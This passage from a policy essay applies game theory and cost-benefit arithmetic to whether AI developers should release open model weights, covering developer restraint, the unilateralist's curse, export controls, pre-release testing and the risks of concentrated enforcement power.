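As the benefits of release grow, restraint therefore becomes unstable before it becomes undesirable. This does not depend on the particular numbers. Suppose a release does harm *h* to each developer, and a developer gains *g*₁ by publishing alone or *g*₂ by publishing together with its rival. Publishing alone is then better for a developer than joint restraint when the benefit *b* is above *h* − *g*₁, but joint release is better than joint restraint only when *b* is above *h* − *g*₂. As long as a developer gains more by publishing alone than by sharing the attention, restraint collapses when *b* is between these two thresholds, even though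 both developers would have been better off keeping it. Stronger competition for users widens this range. The fact that several developers publish is therefore weak evidence that publishing is good, even for them.

### Which developer publishes first

The benefit *b* helps both developers equally, but a company that wants to lead the field may count a rival's gain as its own loss. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models developers that care only about their position relative to their best rival. Opening a model brings its developer bug fixes, improvements and recruits from the wider community, but rivals can also learn from it. Such a developer therefore opens its model only if it gains more than its best rival does.

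For example, suppose three developers have made 10, 9 and 5 units of progress. If the leader would gain 2 by publishing but raise the second developer by 3, its lead would shrink from 1 to nothing, so it keeps its model closed. If the last developer would gain 2 and raise the leader by only 0.5, its deficit would shrink from 5 to 3.5, so it publishes. Trailing developers therefore have the strongest reason to publish when others hold back. This fits a market in which Chinese challengers publish their flagship models and the leading American laboratories keep theirs closed. It also weakens any agreement to hold back, because if the agreement had worked until then, a trailing developer that broke it would release the most capable model that anyone could download.

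Mladenovic and colleagues measure social welfare by total scientific progress. In their model, opening always adds to that total, so society does best when everyone opens everything. They also give a condition under which developers' own choices maximise welfare, but the condition only describes a stable outcome. An outcome in which everyone stays closed can meet it while producing the least progress. Their model is more useful for predicting who will publish than for judging whether anyone should, because it leaves out harm to other people.

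### What society would choose

A joint release can suit both developers and hurt everyone else, or the reverse. Let *N* be its effect on everyone except the two developers, with the harm subtracted from the good. Society as a whole does better with joint release than with joint restraint if

2(*b* − 2) + *N* > 0.

The table gives the left-hand side of this condition for one value of *b* from each type of game, first when other people gain 4 and then when they lose 4.

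| *b* | What the developers do | Total if others gain 4 | Total if others lose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Hold back, given enough trust | +1 | −7 |
| 1.5 | Publish, but would prefer joint restraint | +3 | −5 |
| 2.5 | Publish, and prefer it | +5 | −3 |

When *b* is 2.5 and other people lose 4, the developers are content with a release that leaves society worse off by 3. When *b* is 0.5 and other people gain 4, the developers may succeed in holding back, which leaves society worse off by 1. When *b* is 1.5, they fail to hold back, and whether anyone else should regret this depends on *N*. Askell and colleagues compare such cases to a price war, which companies would like to end but which benefits their customers. Antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to end one.

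An agreement among developers to withhold their weights could therefore be a safety measure or something close to a cartel, and nobody can tell which from the developers' payoffs alone. Commey gives reasons to expect mistakes in both directions. A company may restrict access too much, because keeping a model closed protects its subscription income, its hold over users and its supply of data about them, whether or not it makes anyone safer. It may also publish too readily, because the harm from misuse falls on other people.

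### How developers could keep an agreement

Where joint restraint is worth having, Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely:

- more trust that the others will cooperate;
- a larger reward when everyone does;
- a smaller loss for a developer that cooperates alone;
- a smaller gain for a developer that takes advantage of the others;
- a larger loss when nobody cooperates.

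In the original release game, without *b*, reducing the lone abstainer's commercial loss from 2 to 0.5 lowers the trust each developer needs from 75% to 60%. Reducing the sole publisher's gain from 2 to 1 has the same effect. Large customers could reduce the abstainer's loss by promising not to drop a supplier for holding back.

Reassurance can be enough in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. At *b* = 1.5, a developer certain that its rival will hold back still gains 0.5 by publishing. But developers face the same choice with each generation of models, and they can punish a rival that publishes by publishing all their own later models. A developer that breaks the agreement then gains *b* − 1 in the first generation and loses 2 − *b* in every later one. Holding back is worthwhile if a developer gives the next generation at least *b* − 1 times as much weight as the present one. That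 minimum is a fifth at *b* = 1.2 and nine-tenths at *b* = 1.9. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a game played once, since a developer that gets far enough ahead may have no later round to worry about.

A promise of restraint is also hard to make binding. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) suggests that the most common way to commit oneself is to take an action that is hard to reverse. Publishing weights is hard to reverse, but a developer that withholds them can change its mind at any time. Promising to withhold weights only for as long as other developers do is safer than promising it unconditionally. The others would soon know about a breach, because everyone can see when weights appear online, but they could not reverse it.

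Developers also change their own rules. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of leading developers' safety policies. One developer changed its response to a high risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". It disclosed the change in a log, so it deceived nobody, but a rival that had been relying on the earlier policy would have had to reconsider its own.

Restraint can also fail even if nobody wants it to. A contributor to the forum discussion *how do open ai models affect incentive to race* imagines a developer, Alice, who has the best open model and would like AI progress to slow down, but also wants to keep her position. When Bob publishes a very good open model, Alice has a reason to release her next one sooner.

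### When a rival publishes anyway

If a developer cannot get any agreement and knows that a rival will publish, publishing is its best move in the release game, but mostly for commercial reasons. Whether its release would be good for other people depends on what it adds to the rival's release.

Suppose each point of quality in the best open model causes 3 units of harm and 2 units of good, and the developer's own model has a quality of 10. Suppose also that each additional open model adds 1.5 units of good through competition, language coverage or an origin that some users trust. These added benefits accumulate across models instead of depending only on the best one.

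| Best model already open | Harm added | Good added by quality | Other good added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | −8.5 |
| Quality 9 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Quality 10 or better | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |

If the harm and good from a release both depended only on the best open model, they would shrink together as the rival's model got better, and the release would never do more good than harm. With a strong rival, restraint would prevent little harm and withhold little benefit. The release is worthwhile only because of the additional 1.5. A closed developer can't take credit for preventing much harm if an equally dangerous model is already public, and an open developer can't claim large research benefits for a model that gives scientists nothing new. Landolt and colleagues reached a related result in their game between attackers and defenders, in which welfare depended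 on the gap between the two sides' models and not on how capable the models were.

Some harms also add up, because a second model may be cheaper to run or have weaker safeguards. The benefits that add up have to outweigh these harms. This also affects Hedlin's argument that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority. A safer American model would do little to stop attackers, who could still choose the more dangerous Chinese models. It would mainly help law-abiding users who would otherwise run a less reliable model or one they did not trust.

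A restricted model can soon have a rival, as happened in 2026. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April because the model could build sophisticated exploits without help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that an open-weight model from Z.AI had also become strong at this within about five months. They consider its safeguards too weak and expect it to help malicious actors considerably, though they acknowledge that defenders can use it too. By then, Anthropic's restraint had achieved most of what it could, and continuing it would prevent less harm each month.

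Z.AI was in a different position, because GLM-5.3 was well ahead of the company's previous model. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.AI held back the weights for two weeks in August because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. By Z.AI's own figures, it scored 54.4 on a test of exploiting flaws, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2. The American testing centre CAISI later called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Z.AI therefore could not argue, as developers catching up with existing open models can, that its release added neither harm nor benefit.

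### Two ways to misuse the comparison

A developer can also make the mistake of treating a rival's future release as if it had already happened. Suppose two developers have identical models, and publishing either would do 10 units of harm and 6 units of good. Each reasons that the other will publish anyway, so its own release adds no harm. If both act on this, each is right about its own marginal effect, but together they leave people 4 units worse off. This is the stag hunt again, with each developer using its low trust in the other to justify publishing. The comparison should include what a rival has already published, but it should count a possible future release only if nobody can persuade the rival to hold back, and then only in proportion to how likely the release is.

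The other mistake is to ask only whether the added harm is small, since small additions accumulate over a series of releases, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also warns. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open release against the previous one a slippery slope.

This objection is strong against a test that considers only whether each release adds little harm. If five successive releases each add 1 unit of harm and 0.5 units of good, each may look harmless, but together they leave people 2.5 units worse off. The objection is weaker against a test that weighs the added harm against the added good. If each release adds 1 unit of harm and 2 units of good, each one leaves people better off, and the series does 5 units of harm and 10 of good. The comparison still requires honest estimates of both, and a developer that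 slightly overstates the good each time can do a great deal of damage over ten releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each model.

### When each developer waits for another

The argument so far has assumed that publishing gives the developer a commercial advantage. But a company that sells access to its model may lose more revenue from departing customers than it earns by publishing. If the release would be good for everyone else, the problem is then that the company has a reason to withhold it.

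Suppose a developer loses 2 by publishing, each of two developers gains 3 if either publishes, and a second release adds nothing. A developer that publishes ends up with 1, while one that lets the other publish gets 3. Each would rather publish than have no release, but would prefer that the other do it. If they can't coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which each publishes with probability 1/3, because not publishing is then worth an average of 3 × 1/3 = 1, the same as publishing. The chance that neither publishes is then (2/3)² ≈ 44%.

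Adding developers does not solve this problem. With five, the same calculation gives a 60% chance that nobody publishes, because each developer can rely on more others to publish. Economists expect this free riding with a best-shot good.

Developers have less reason to publish if most of the benefit goes to outsiders. Suppose a release costs its publisher 2 and brings a gain of 1 to each of the two developers and 10 to the rest of the world. The total net gain would be 10 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 10, but the publisher would lose 1, so neither developer publishes. A government could change this by paying one of them slightly more than 1. Paying both would waste money, because the second release adds nothing.

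Some companies and public bodies already pay for open models. Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on developing them and on the computing, research and users around them, according to *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It can recover part of this through chip sales. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. It also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. Nvidia has little reason to pay for such models, so public money would probably add more there than in fields where chip makers and cloud companies already have an interest.

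The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour to encourage American open weights. Like a subsidy, legal protection can make publishing more attractive. But if it shields developers from claims by people their models have harmed, developers also have less reason to consider that harm. A subsidy that depends on passing safety tests would avoid this problem.

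A subsidy makes sense only if the release would do more good than harm. This is usually clear for small models and for models in neglected languages. It is least clear for the best closed models, which could do the most damage and which their owners have the strongest commercial reasons to withhold.

### Developers who disagree about what is best

The developers discussed so far act in their own interest, but restraint can also fail among developers who want only what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action without the others' consent. Each member estimates how much good the action would do and acts if the estimate is positive. Some estimates are too high and others too low, but the action goes ahead if even one is positive.

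Let *V* be the true value of a release and *F* the distribution function of the developers' errors, and suppose that the errors are symmetric around zero. If the release is harmful, one developer correctly judges it so with probability *F*(−*V*). With *N* developers who err independently, the probability that at least one publishes is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose five developers each estimate the value of a release whose true value is −1, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Each has a 69% chance of correctly judging the value to be negative, so the chance that all five do is 0.69⁵ ≈ 16%. At least one therefore publishes 84% of the time, even though none of them is selfish and each is more often right than wrong.

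Requiring unanimous consent is safer when a release is harmful, but it can also block beneficial releases. If the true value is +1, the chance that all five recognise this is again only 16%, so a unanimity rule blocks the release 84% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same problem with the sign reversed, and give the United Nations Security Council veto as an example. A majority vote does much better in both cases.

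| Rule | Right decision when the true value is −1 | Right decision when the true value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer may publish | 16% | 99.7% |
| All five must agree | 99.7% | 16% |
| At least three must agree | 83% | 83% |

People who make the shared-risk argument usually point only to the 16% in the first row. If releases can also do good, the 16% in the second row is just as serious, unless a harmful release would be much worse than a missed good one. One reason to think it would be is that a release cannot be undone. This may justify requiring four votes instead of three, but it does not automatically justify giving every developer a veto.

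These figures assume that the developers make independent mistakes. If all five rely on the same flawed test, they are all right or all wrong. Somebody then publishes the harmful model 31% of the time instead of 84%, but a majority is right only 69% of the time instead of 83%. Real developers fall in between, because they share benchmarks and published research but differ in culture, country and commercial interest. Independent testers such as AISI can make everyone's estimates more accurate, but if everyone relies on the same few testers, a vote improves accuracy less.

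### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation share their evidence, defer to a vote or an existing institution, or become more cautious on their own. A developer that can't consult the others should assume its own estimate is the highest and ask what the release is probably worth in that case, because only then does its decision change the outcome. In their example, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a developer should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two developers, or above 1 when there are four.

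Scientists have held back before until they could decide as a group. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its dangers. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing the research. The microbiologists were one professional community and had a fairly short pause in mind, whereas AI developers are companies in rival countries, and some depend on publishing for their growth.

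It is also unclear who should vote on a release. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who can take an action may be unusually favourable to it, because sceptics never developed the means to do it. Companies with powerful open-weight models would probably vote to publish, while closed developers would vote for restraint. Neither vote would include the hospitals, researchers and victims of crime who account for most of *B* and *H*. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility of letting everyone affected vote, but leave the question open.

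*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, draws on their concession that acting without permission may have done more good than harm in the past. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, probably against the judgment of most people with access to them. They suggest that such successes may be easier to remember than the failures, and that the curse may have offset an excessive deference to authority. The historical record is a good reason not to impose a general ban on developers publishing without a consensus. It is less reassuring about models whose worst effects would be irreversible. In 1859, an Australian landowner imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

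### Telling disagreement from free riding

Disagreement about a release and free riding can lead to the same behaviour, but they need different remedies. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether the developer would still publish if it bore all the harm and received all the good. If it would, it sincerely thinks the release is worthwhile, though it may be mistaken; otherwise, it is taking a private gain at other people's expense.

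Better evidence can change the mind of a developer that sincerely believes in a release, but it does little to stop developers in a prisoner's dilemma, who may already agree that joint restraint would be better for both of them. In a stag hunt, a promise by the others to hold back removes the fear of being the only one to abstain. But a sincere developer may take that promise as a further reason to publish, since nobody else will now provide the benefit.

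The same question applies to restraint. A closed developer that says it is withholding a model for safety may believe this and also be protecting its income. The dispute of July 2026 was partly about market share and partly about facts, such as whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Tests could settle some of the factual questions, but not the conflict over market share. A developer's choices reveal most about its motives when safety and profit conflict. Moonshot removed security material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which made the model less useful to customers who wanted help with their own security. That is modest evidence of concern for other people.

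## How the benefits change the case for enforcement

A government that doubts developers' motives, or their ability to hold back together, can try to compel restraint. In the release game, a fine of more than 3 units for publishing would make both developers hold back, whatever each expected the other to do. But enforcement doesn't make restraint more desirable. The same fine would also make both hold back when *b* is 2.5, even though both would then be better off publishing.

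Enforcement also has drawbacks that voluntary restraint does not. Officials have to test models, inspect data centres and take offenders to court. Law-abiding users lose the benefits of openness even if criminals ignore the rules. Someone also has to decide which models developers may publish, which gives that person or body a great deal of power over a technology that many people depend on.

### How much compliance enforcement needs

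Because an attacker needs only one dangerous model, a rule that four developers obey and a fifth ignores may prevent no harm at all. Suppose that full compliance would prevent 100 units of harm and give up 20 units of benefit, and that enforcement achieves it with probability *q*. Otherwise compliance is partial, which prevents nothing but still gives up 5 units of benefit, because the obedient developers withhold their models. Enforcement itself costs 5 either way. It is worthwhile if

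*q*(100 − 20) − 5(1 − *q*) − 5 > 0,

which means that *q* has to be above 10/85, or about 12%. An official who ignored the benefits would compare 100*q* with the cost of 5 and would settle for 5%.

| Harm that full compliance prevents | Compliance needed, counting benefits | Compliance needed, ignoring benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 20% |
| 30 | 67% | 17% |
| 100 | 12% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% |

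When the harm is 1,000, counting the benefits raises the chance of full compliance needed to justify enforcement from 0.5% to 1%. Hardly anyone could tell those chances apart, so the benefits rarely change the decision. When the harm is 30, counting the benefits raises the required chance from one in six to two in three, which is enough to decide whether to enforce. When the harm is below 25, enforcement leaves people worse off even if compliance is perfect.

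Partial compliance may delay the first dangerous release, which would make enforcement a little easier to justify. If that delay prevented 5% of the harm, the threshold would fall from 12% to 6% when the harm is 100, but only from 67% to 63% when the harm is 30.

High values of *q* are hard to reach when many developers have to comply. If five developers each have an independent 80% chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is only 33%. To reach the 67% threshold, each would have to be 92% likely to comply. The 12% threshold would require only 65% each. The developers' decisions are not actually independent, because most of the leading open models come from China and the Chinese government could bind all of their developers with one order.

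### What each kind of enforcement prevents and gives up

Governments can intervene at several points, from the chips used to train a model to the company that uses it. The entries in this table are judgments, explained below.

| Target | Harm it can prevent | Benefits it gives up | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by domestic firms | Hidden faults and dependence, but very little criminal misuse | Cheap, adaptable models for those firms | Using a renamed copy |
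| Publishing or hosting | Misuse, if every capable developer complies | Most benefits of the models it covers | Publishing or hosting abroad |
| Release without testing | Misuse of the models that fail | Those models, and some delay for the others | Publishing from a country that requires no test |
| Chips and distillation | Training of more dangerous models in future | Some competition and better open models later | Smuggling and fake accounts |

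### Bans on use

The ban on Chinese open models that the US government considered in July 2026 would have applied to American companies. As a defense against misuse, it resembles partial compliance in the example, because it gives up benefits and, as Anthropic objected, the companies that would obey it are not the likely attackers. Brookings, a Washington think tank, says such bans also invite retaliation and reduce the incentive to innovate. It compares them to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices for American buyers.

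No general ban had followed by early December, but the government had taken narrower steps. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A bill moving through Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House chairmen's report of 20 November makes 12 recommendations, none binding until Congress or an agency adopts it. They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Smalley also lists a systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials", a record of the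 models a product contains.

The case for these narrow bans is stronger than the case for the general one. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations fail to detect. If a hidden fault could shut down a power station, the harm would begin with the operator that used the model. An operator that complies protects itself and its customers even if every other operator ignores the rule, so the weakest-link problem mostly disappears. The loss from a ban is also small if another model can do the same job. Neither point applies to a start-up that uses Qwen to summarise customer complaints.

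A bill of materials would keep almost all of the benefits. It would also help companies that, like many of Cursor's customers, don't know a product contains a Chinese model. But it depends on companies being honest about what they use, and a broad ban would give them a reason to lie.

### Limits on publishing and hosting

The Trump administration had considered stronger measures in 2025 before dropping them, according to an Axios report summarised by PPC Land, a marketing news site. One was a White House order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with listed foreign organisations.

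The case of Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, suggests that the Entity List would have done little to stop releases. The company is already on the list, which may have made GLM-5.3 harder to train, but it still published the model's weights. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and according to the House Homeland Security Committee, users can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

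Making hosts liable would mainly affect law-abiding customers, since most people who use large open models rely on a hosting company. A well-equipped criminal group can run such a model on its own machines. Less capable criminals do need a host, but hosts are among the few who can monitor how people use an open model and ban those who misuse it. A rule that drove reputable hosts out of the market would remove that check.

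A government could also forbid its own developers to publish model weights. If the United States did this alone, it would prevent little harm at present, because the most capable open models are Chinese. An article in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, makes an argument similar to Hedlin's and adds that a ban would probably not slow China's progress. Such a law might also be unconstitutional. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

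American law has recently moved away from controlling weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export category for model weights, which excluded published weights. The Trump administration formally abolished the category in November 2026, in the same rule that tightened its controls on chips.

### Testing before release

Mandatory testing loses fewer benefits because harmless models pass. If full compliance with a testing rule meant losing 8 units of benefit instead of 20, the threshold would fall from 67% to 37% when the harm is 30, but only from 12% to 10% when the harm is 100. Precise rules are therefore most valuable in close cases, where a test is also most likely to be wrong.

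According to an article at Tech Policy Press, banning open models is a terrible idea, but there is no reason to exempt them from the risk-reduction duties that should apply to closed models. The voluntary reviews in the American framework of August 2026 cover only closed models, so they exempt open releases, which nobody can reverse.

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties to open and closed models alike. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it and reduce the risks. Below that threshold, providers of openly licensed models are exempt from some of the documentation duties that apply to closed models. The EU can thus leave most open models alone while keeping some control over the largest.

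Training size is only a rough guide to danger, however. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. A dangerous model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train in one year would take 10²⁵ the next, and after that it would fall below the threshold. The European Commission can also designate smaller models, but it has to notice them first. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, also points out that removing a model's safeguards takes so little computing that it counts as a minor change, so a user who does it does not take on a provider's duties.

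### Chips and distillation

The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies long before anyone publishes a model. Export controls already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent similar chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's export control bureau announced the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through remote access (BIS, 2026).

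According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is the capacity of roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

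The limit is too high to affect most users of open models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for running Kimi K3 efficiently, which is well below the threshold. The rule mainly affects companies that train large models or serve many customers, and it does not restrict weights that are already public.

Chip controls have the advantage that no Chinese developer has to agree to them. They depend on only a few sellers complying, because Nvidia designs most of the leading chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after developers have lost control of their weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

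The harm to open models comes later. If Chinese developers have less computing power, their future open models will be weaker or arrive later, and everyone who relies on them will have less to choose from. A longer lag behind closed models gives defenders more time to prepare, but it also increases the advantage of whoever controls the closed ones. Chip controls might make Chinese models less capable without making them less open, because developers short of chips may even have more reason to publish. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve their users while also training their next models, and publishing the weights lets other companies do the serving.

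The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will divert them. It exempts qualifying users with American headquarters if the supplier reports the sale. An American cloud company could therefore find it easier than a Brazilian university to equip a data centre in São Paulo. People need chips to benefit from open weights, so this advantage strengthens the large companies that openness is supposed to keep in check.

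Action against distillation would give up fewer of the benefits, because developers could still publish whatever they train by other means. But it is difficult to enforce, because Anthropic can often identify the accounts responsible only after they have copied a great deal, and the operators use large numbers of fake accounts, according to PPC Land. Hedlin suggests that closed laboratories sell distillation rights to American developers of open models. This would make some of the copying legal and preserve more of the benefits, but it would also make the open models more capable and possibly more dangerous.

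### What China might do

The Chinese government could do more than any other to bring about full compliance. Webster has no doubt that it could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, through the law or by other means, and infers that it did not consider the releases up to Kimi K3 unacceptably risky. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged the world to "encourage open source and openness", which some people took as a promise to keep publishing. In the same speech he also called for security and controllability. Webster concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with those aims.

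He doubts that political dissent would lead to a crackdown, because the authorities already watch the platforms where dissidents would have to organise, and the best open models can need hardware worth millions of dollars. He thinks cyber threats to China's own interests are a more plausible trigger, but notes that American and British testers rated recent Chinese models as significantly weaker than the best closed ones at hacking. Those ratings are now out of date, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have become much better at finding and exploiting flaws. Moonshot still published the K3.1 Pro weights in November.

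If Beijing withheld its most advanced models from foreigners, as it has reportedly considered, it would also have to keep their weights closed at home. That would achieve much of what supporters of enforcement want, but it would leave the Chinese state with exclusive control of its best models.

An agreement between the United States and China would be preferable to either government acting alone. Hedlin argues that the two countries could reach one more easily if both had frontier open models, because their commitments would then be comparable. If the United States proposed limits that applied only to Chinese companies, Beijing could dismiss the proposal as an attempt to damage a competitor. On this view, supporting American open models could eventually make it easier to restrict dangerous ones.

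### Whether restriction drives use out of sight

Incomplete enforcement may be worse than none. Gomes argues that people who lose access to open models and have no supervised alternative turn to informal copies, foreign providers and smuggled chips, which are harder to monitor. If partial compliance adds 10 units of harm in this way, the threshold in the example rises from 12% to 21% when the harm is 100, and from 67% to 80% when it is 30.

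Much of his evidence is about other kinds of restriction. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. At about $30,000 each, that would be some 5,000 chips, or seven times the capacity that requires a licence under the new rule. Smuggling on this scale is serious, but it doesn't show that the buyers got as many chips as they would have without controls, or that the controls made anyone less safe.

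He also cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These tools may not have used open weights. The survey counted organisations rather than users, so a company whose ban had cut the number of users from 1,000 to 10 would count the same as one whose ban had changed nothing.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody oversees someone who runs downloaded weights on a private machine. Restriction can reduce oversight only where some exists, mainly at the companies that host open models, and the argument is plausible there. If American hosts had to drop Kimi, some of their customers would switch to an American model, but others would send their data to Moonshot's own service or run the weights themselves.

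Gomes also compares open weights to strong encryption, whose export the US government failed to restrict in the 1990s because people could copy the code. The comparison works well for weights already online but less well for unpublished models. A few skilled programmers could write encryption software, but only a few companies can train a frontier model. A government has a real chance of preventing such a model's release, but very little chance of stopping its spread afterwards.

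He accepts that restriction can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities. His alternative is to build safeguards into the chips. These safeguards would record large training runs, check in periodically with an oversight body, and tie the most capable models to approved machines so that nobody could copy them without permission. But a model that nobody can copy without permission does not have open weights, so for the most capable models his alternative is a form of restriction. It would also take years to have much effect, because the chips already in use would keep running without the safeguards.

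His argument about who loses is more persuasive. He cites a study that found public cloud regions with AI chips in only 30 countries. Places without such chips cannot train their own advanced models, so adapting smaller open ones may be their best route to independence. If officials in Washington count only American losses when deciding on a restriction, they will underestimate the benefits lost.

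### Models that could help cause mass casualties

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for enforcement where the possible harm is greatest. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of models above certain capability levels, such as models with the skills of an expert virologist.

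They reason that rival states can deter one another, but terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists are able to do. They don't expect companies to keep their weights safe from the most capable states, and think that trying would drive away foreign researchers. But they think publishing weights that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because it would equip people who are much more likely to use such weapons. These people are the opportunists in Commey's analysis, who have no other way to get the capability.

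Suppose the harm in the example is 10,000 instead of 100. Enforcement is then worthwhile if the chance of full compliance is above 0.1%, whether or not we count the 20 units of benefit. Those benefits might also be easier to keep. Hendrycks and colleagues would let virologists with a legitimate need use a model this dangerous after checking their identity.

Almost any measure looks worthwhile with numbers this large, so the numbers need good evidence behind them. Governments would need evidence that the model gives people an ability they could not get from textbooks, existing models or a hired expert. Full compliance also has to be possible, because once an equally dangerous model is public, withholding another prevents very little, however terrible the harm. The argument is therefore strongest before the first such release.

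Governments have more time to learn about the risks from hacking. Astral Codex Ten expects that they would ban open models long before the internet collapsed if criminals did enough damage with them. This is some reason to wait for evidence about cyber risks, though attackers would still have every model published before a ban.

Hendrycks and colleagues take the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. A ban on publishing weights would be easier to monitor than a ban on possession, but nobody could undo a breach, so states would also need some warning of what developers were about to release. The proposal depends on rivals having a common interest. For example, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet collapse because neither country wanted terrorists to have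 them.

### The power to decide

The export controls that took Fable and Mythos offline in the summer of 2026 showed how much power the US government already had over AI. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to either model, even a foreigner living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, as Khawam explains, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend American developers' main products with little notice.

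If governments also suppressed open models, people would depend more on closed models that officials can switch off in this way. Enforcement could then create the concentration of power that openness was meant to prevent, and it would help the companies that own the closed models. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by a supporter of open weights, describes the disagreement as partly about whether restrictions would improve safety or mainly concentrate power in the largest laboratories.

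This danger should be counted as another expected loss from enforcement. If the expected loss from abuse of the enforcer's power is 4 units, the threshold rises from 12% to 16% when the harm is 100, and from 67% to 93% in the close case, where the harm is 30. If the expected loss is 6, enforcement in the close case isn't worthwhile even with perfect compliance. People who fear tyranny more than misuse should therefore oppose enforcement in most close cases, but they may still support it for a model that could help start a pandemic.

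Well-designed rules can reduce this harm. A restriction that applies to any model with a specified dangerous capability gives officials less room to favour friends or punish critics than one that names companies or countries. The Entity List names companies, and the bans that Washington considered in July singled out Chinese models. Such a ban would cover a small, harmless Qwen model but not a dangerous American one.

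At least one body outside the enforcing agency, and preferably several, should do the testing, and none of them should earn money from open or closed models. Gomes also wants several parties to approve any order that restricts the use of chips, as with the codes that protect nuclear weapons, and the same idea could apply to releases. Suppose three independent bodies would each approve an abusive order 20% of the time and a justified one 90% of the time. If two have to agree, an abusive order passes about 10% of the time and a justified one 97% of the time. This advantage disappears if one leader can appoint the heads of all three.

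Developers also need a quick way to appeal, because a year's delay could make a model worthless. The weights would have to stay private during the appeal, since a court could not recall them once they were released. The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), when it held that film censors had to decide quickly, go to court if they wanted to ban a film, and bear the burden of proof. A rule on weights could follow the same pattern, though judges would need technical advice and might have to hear some of the evidence in secret.

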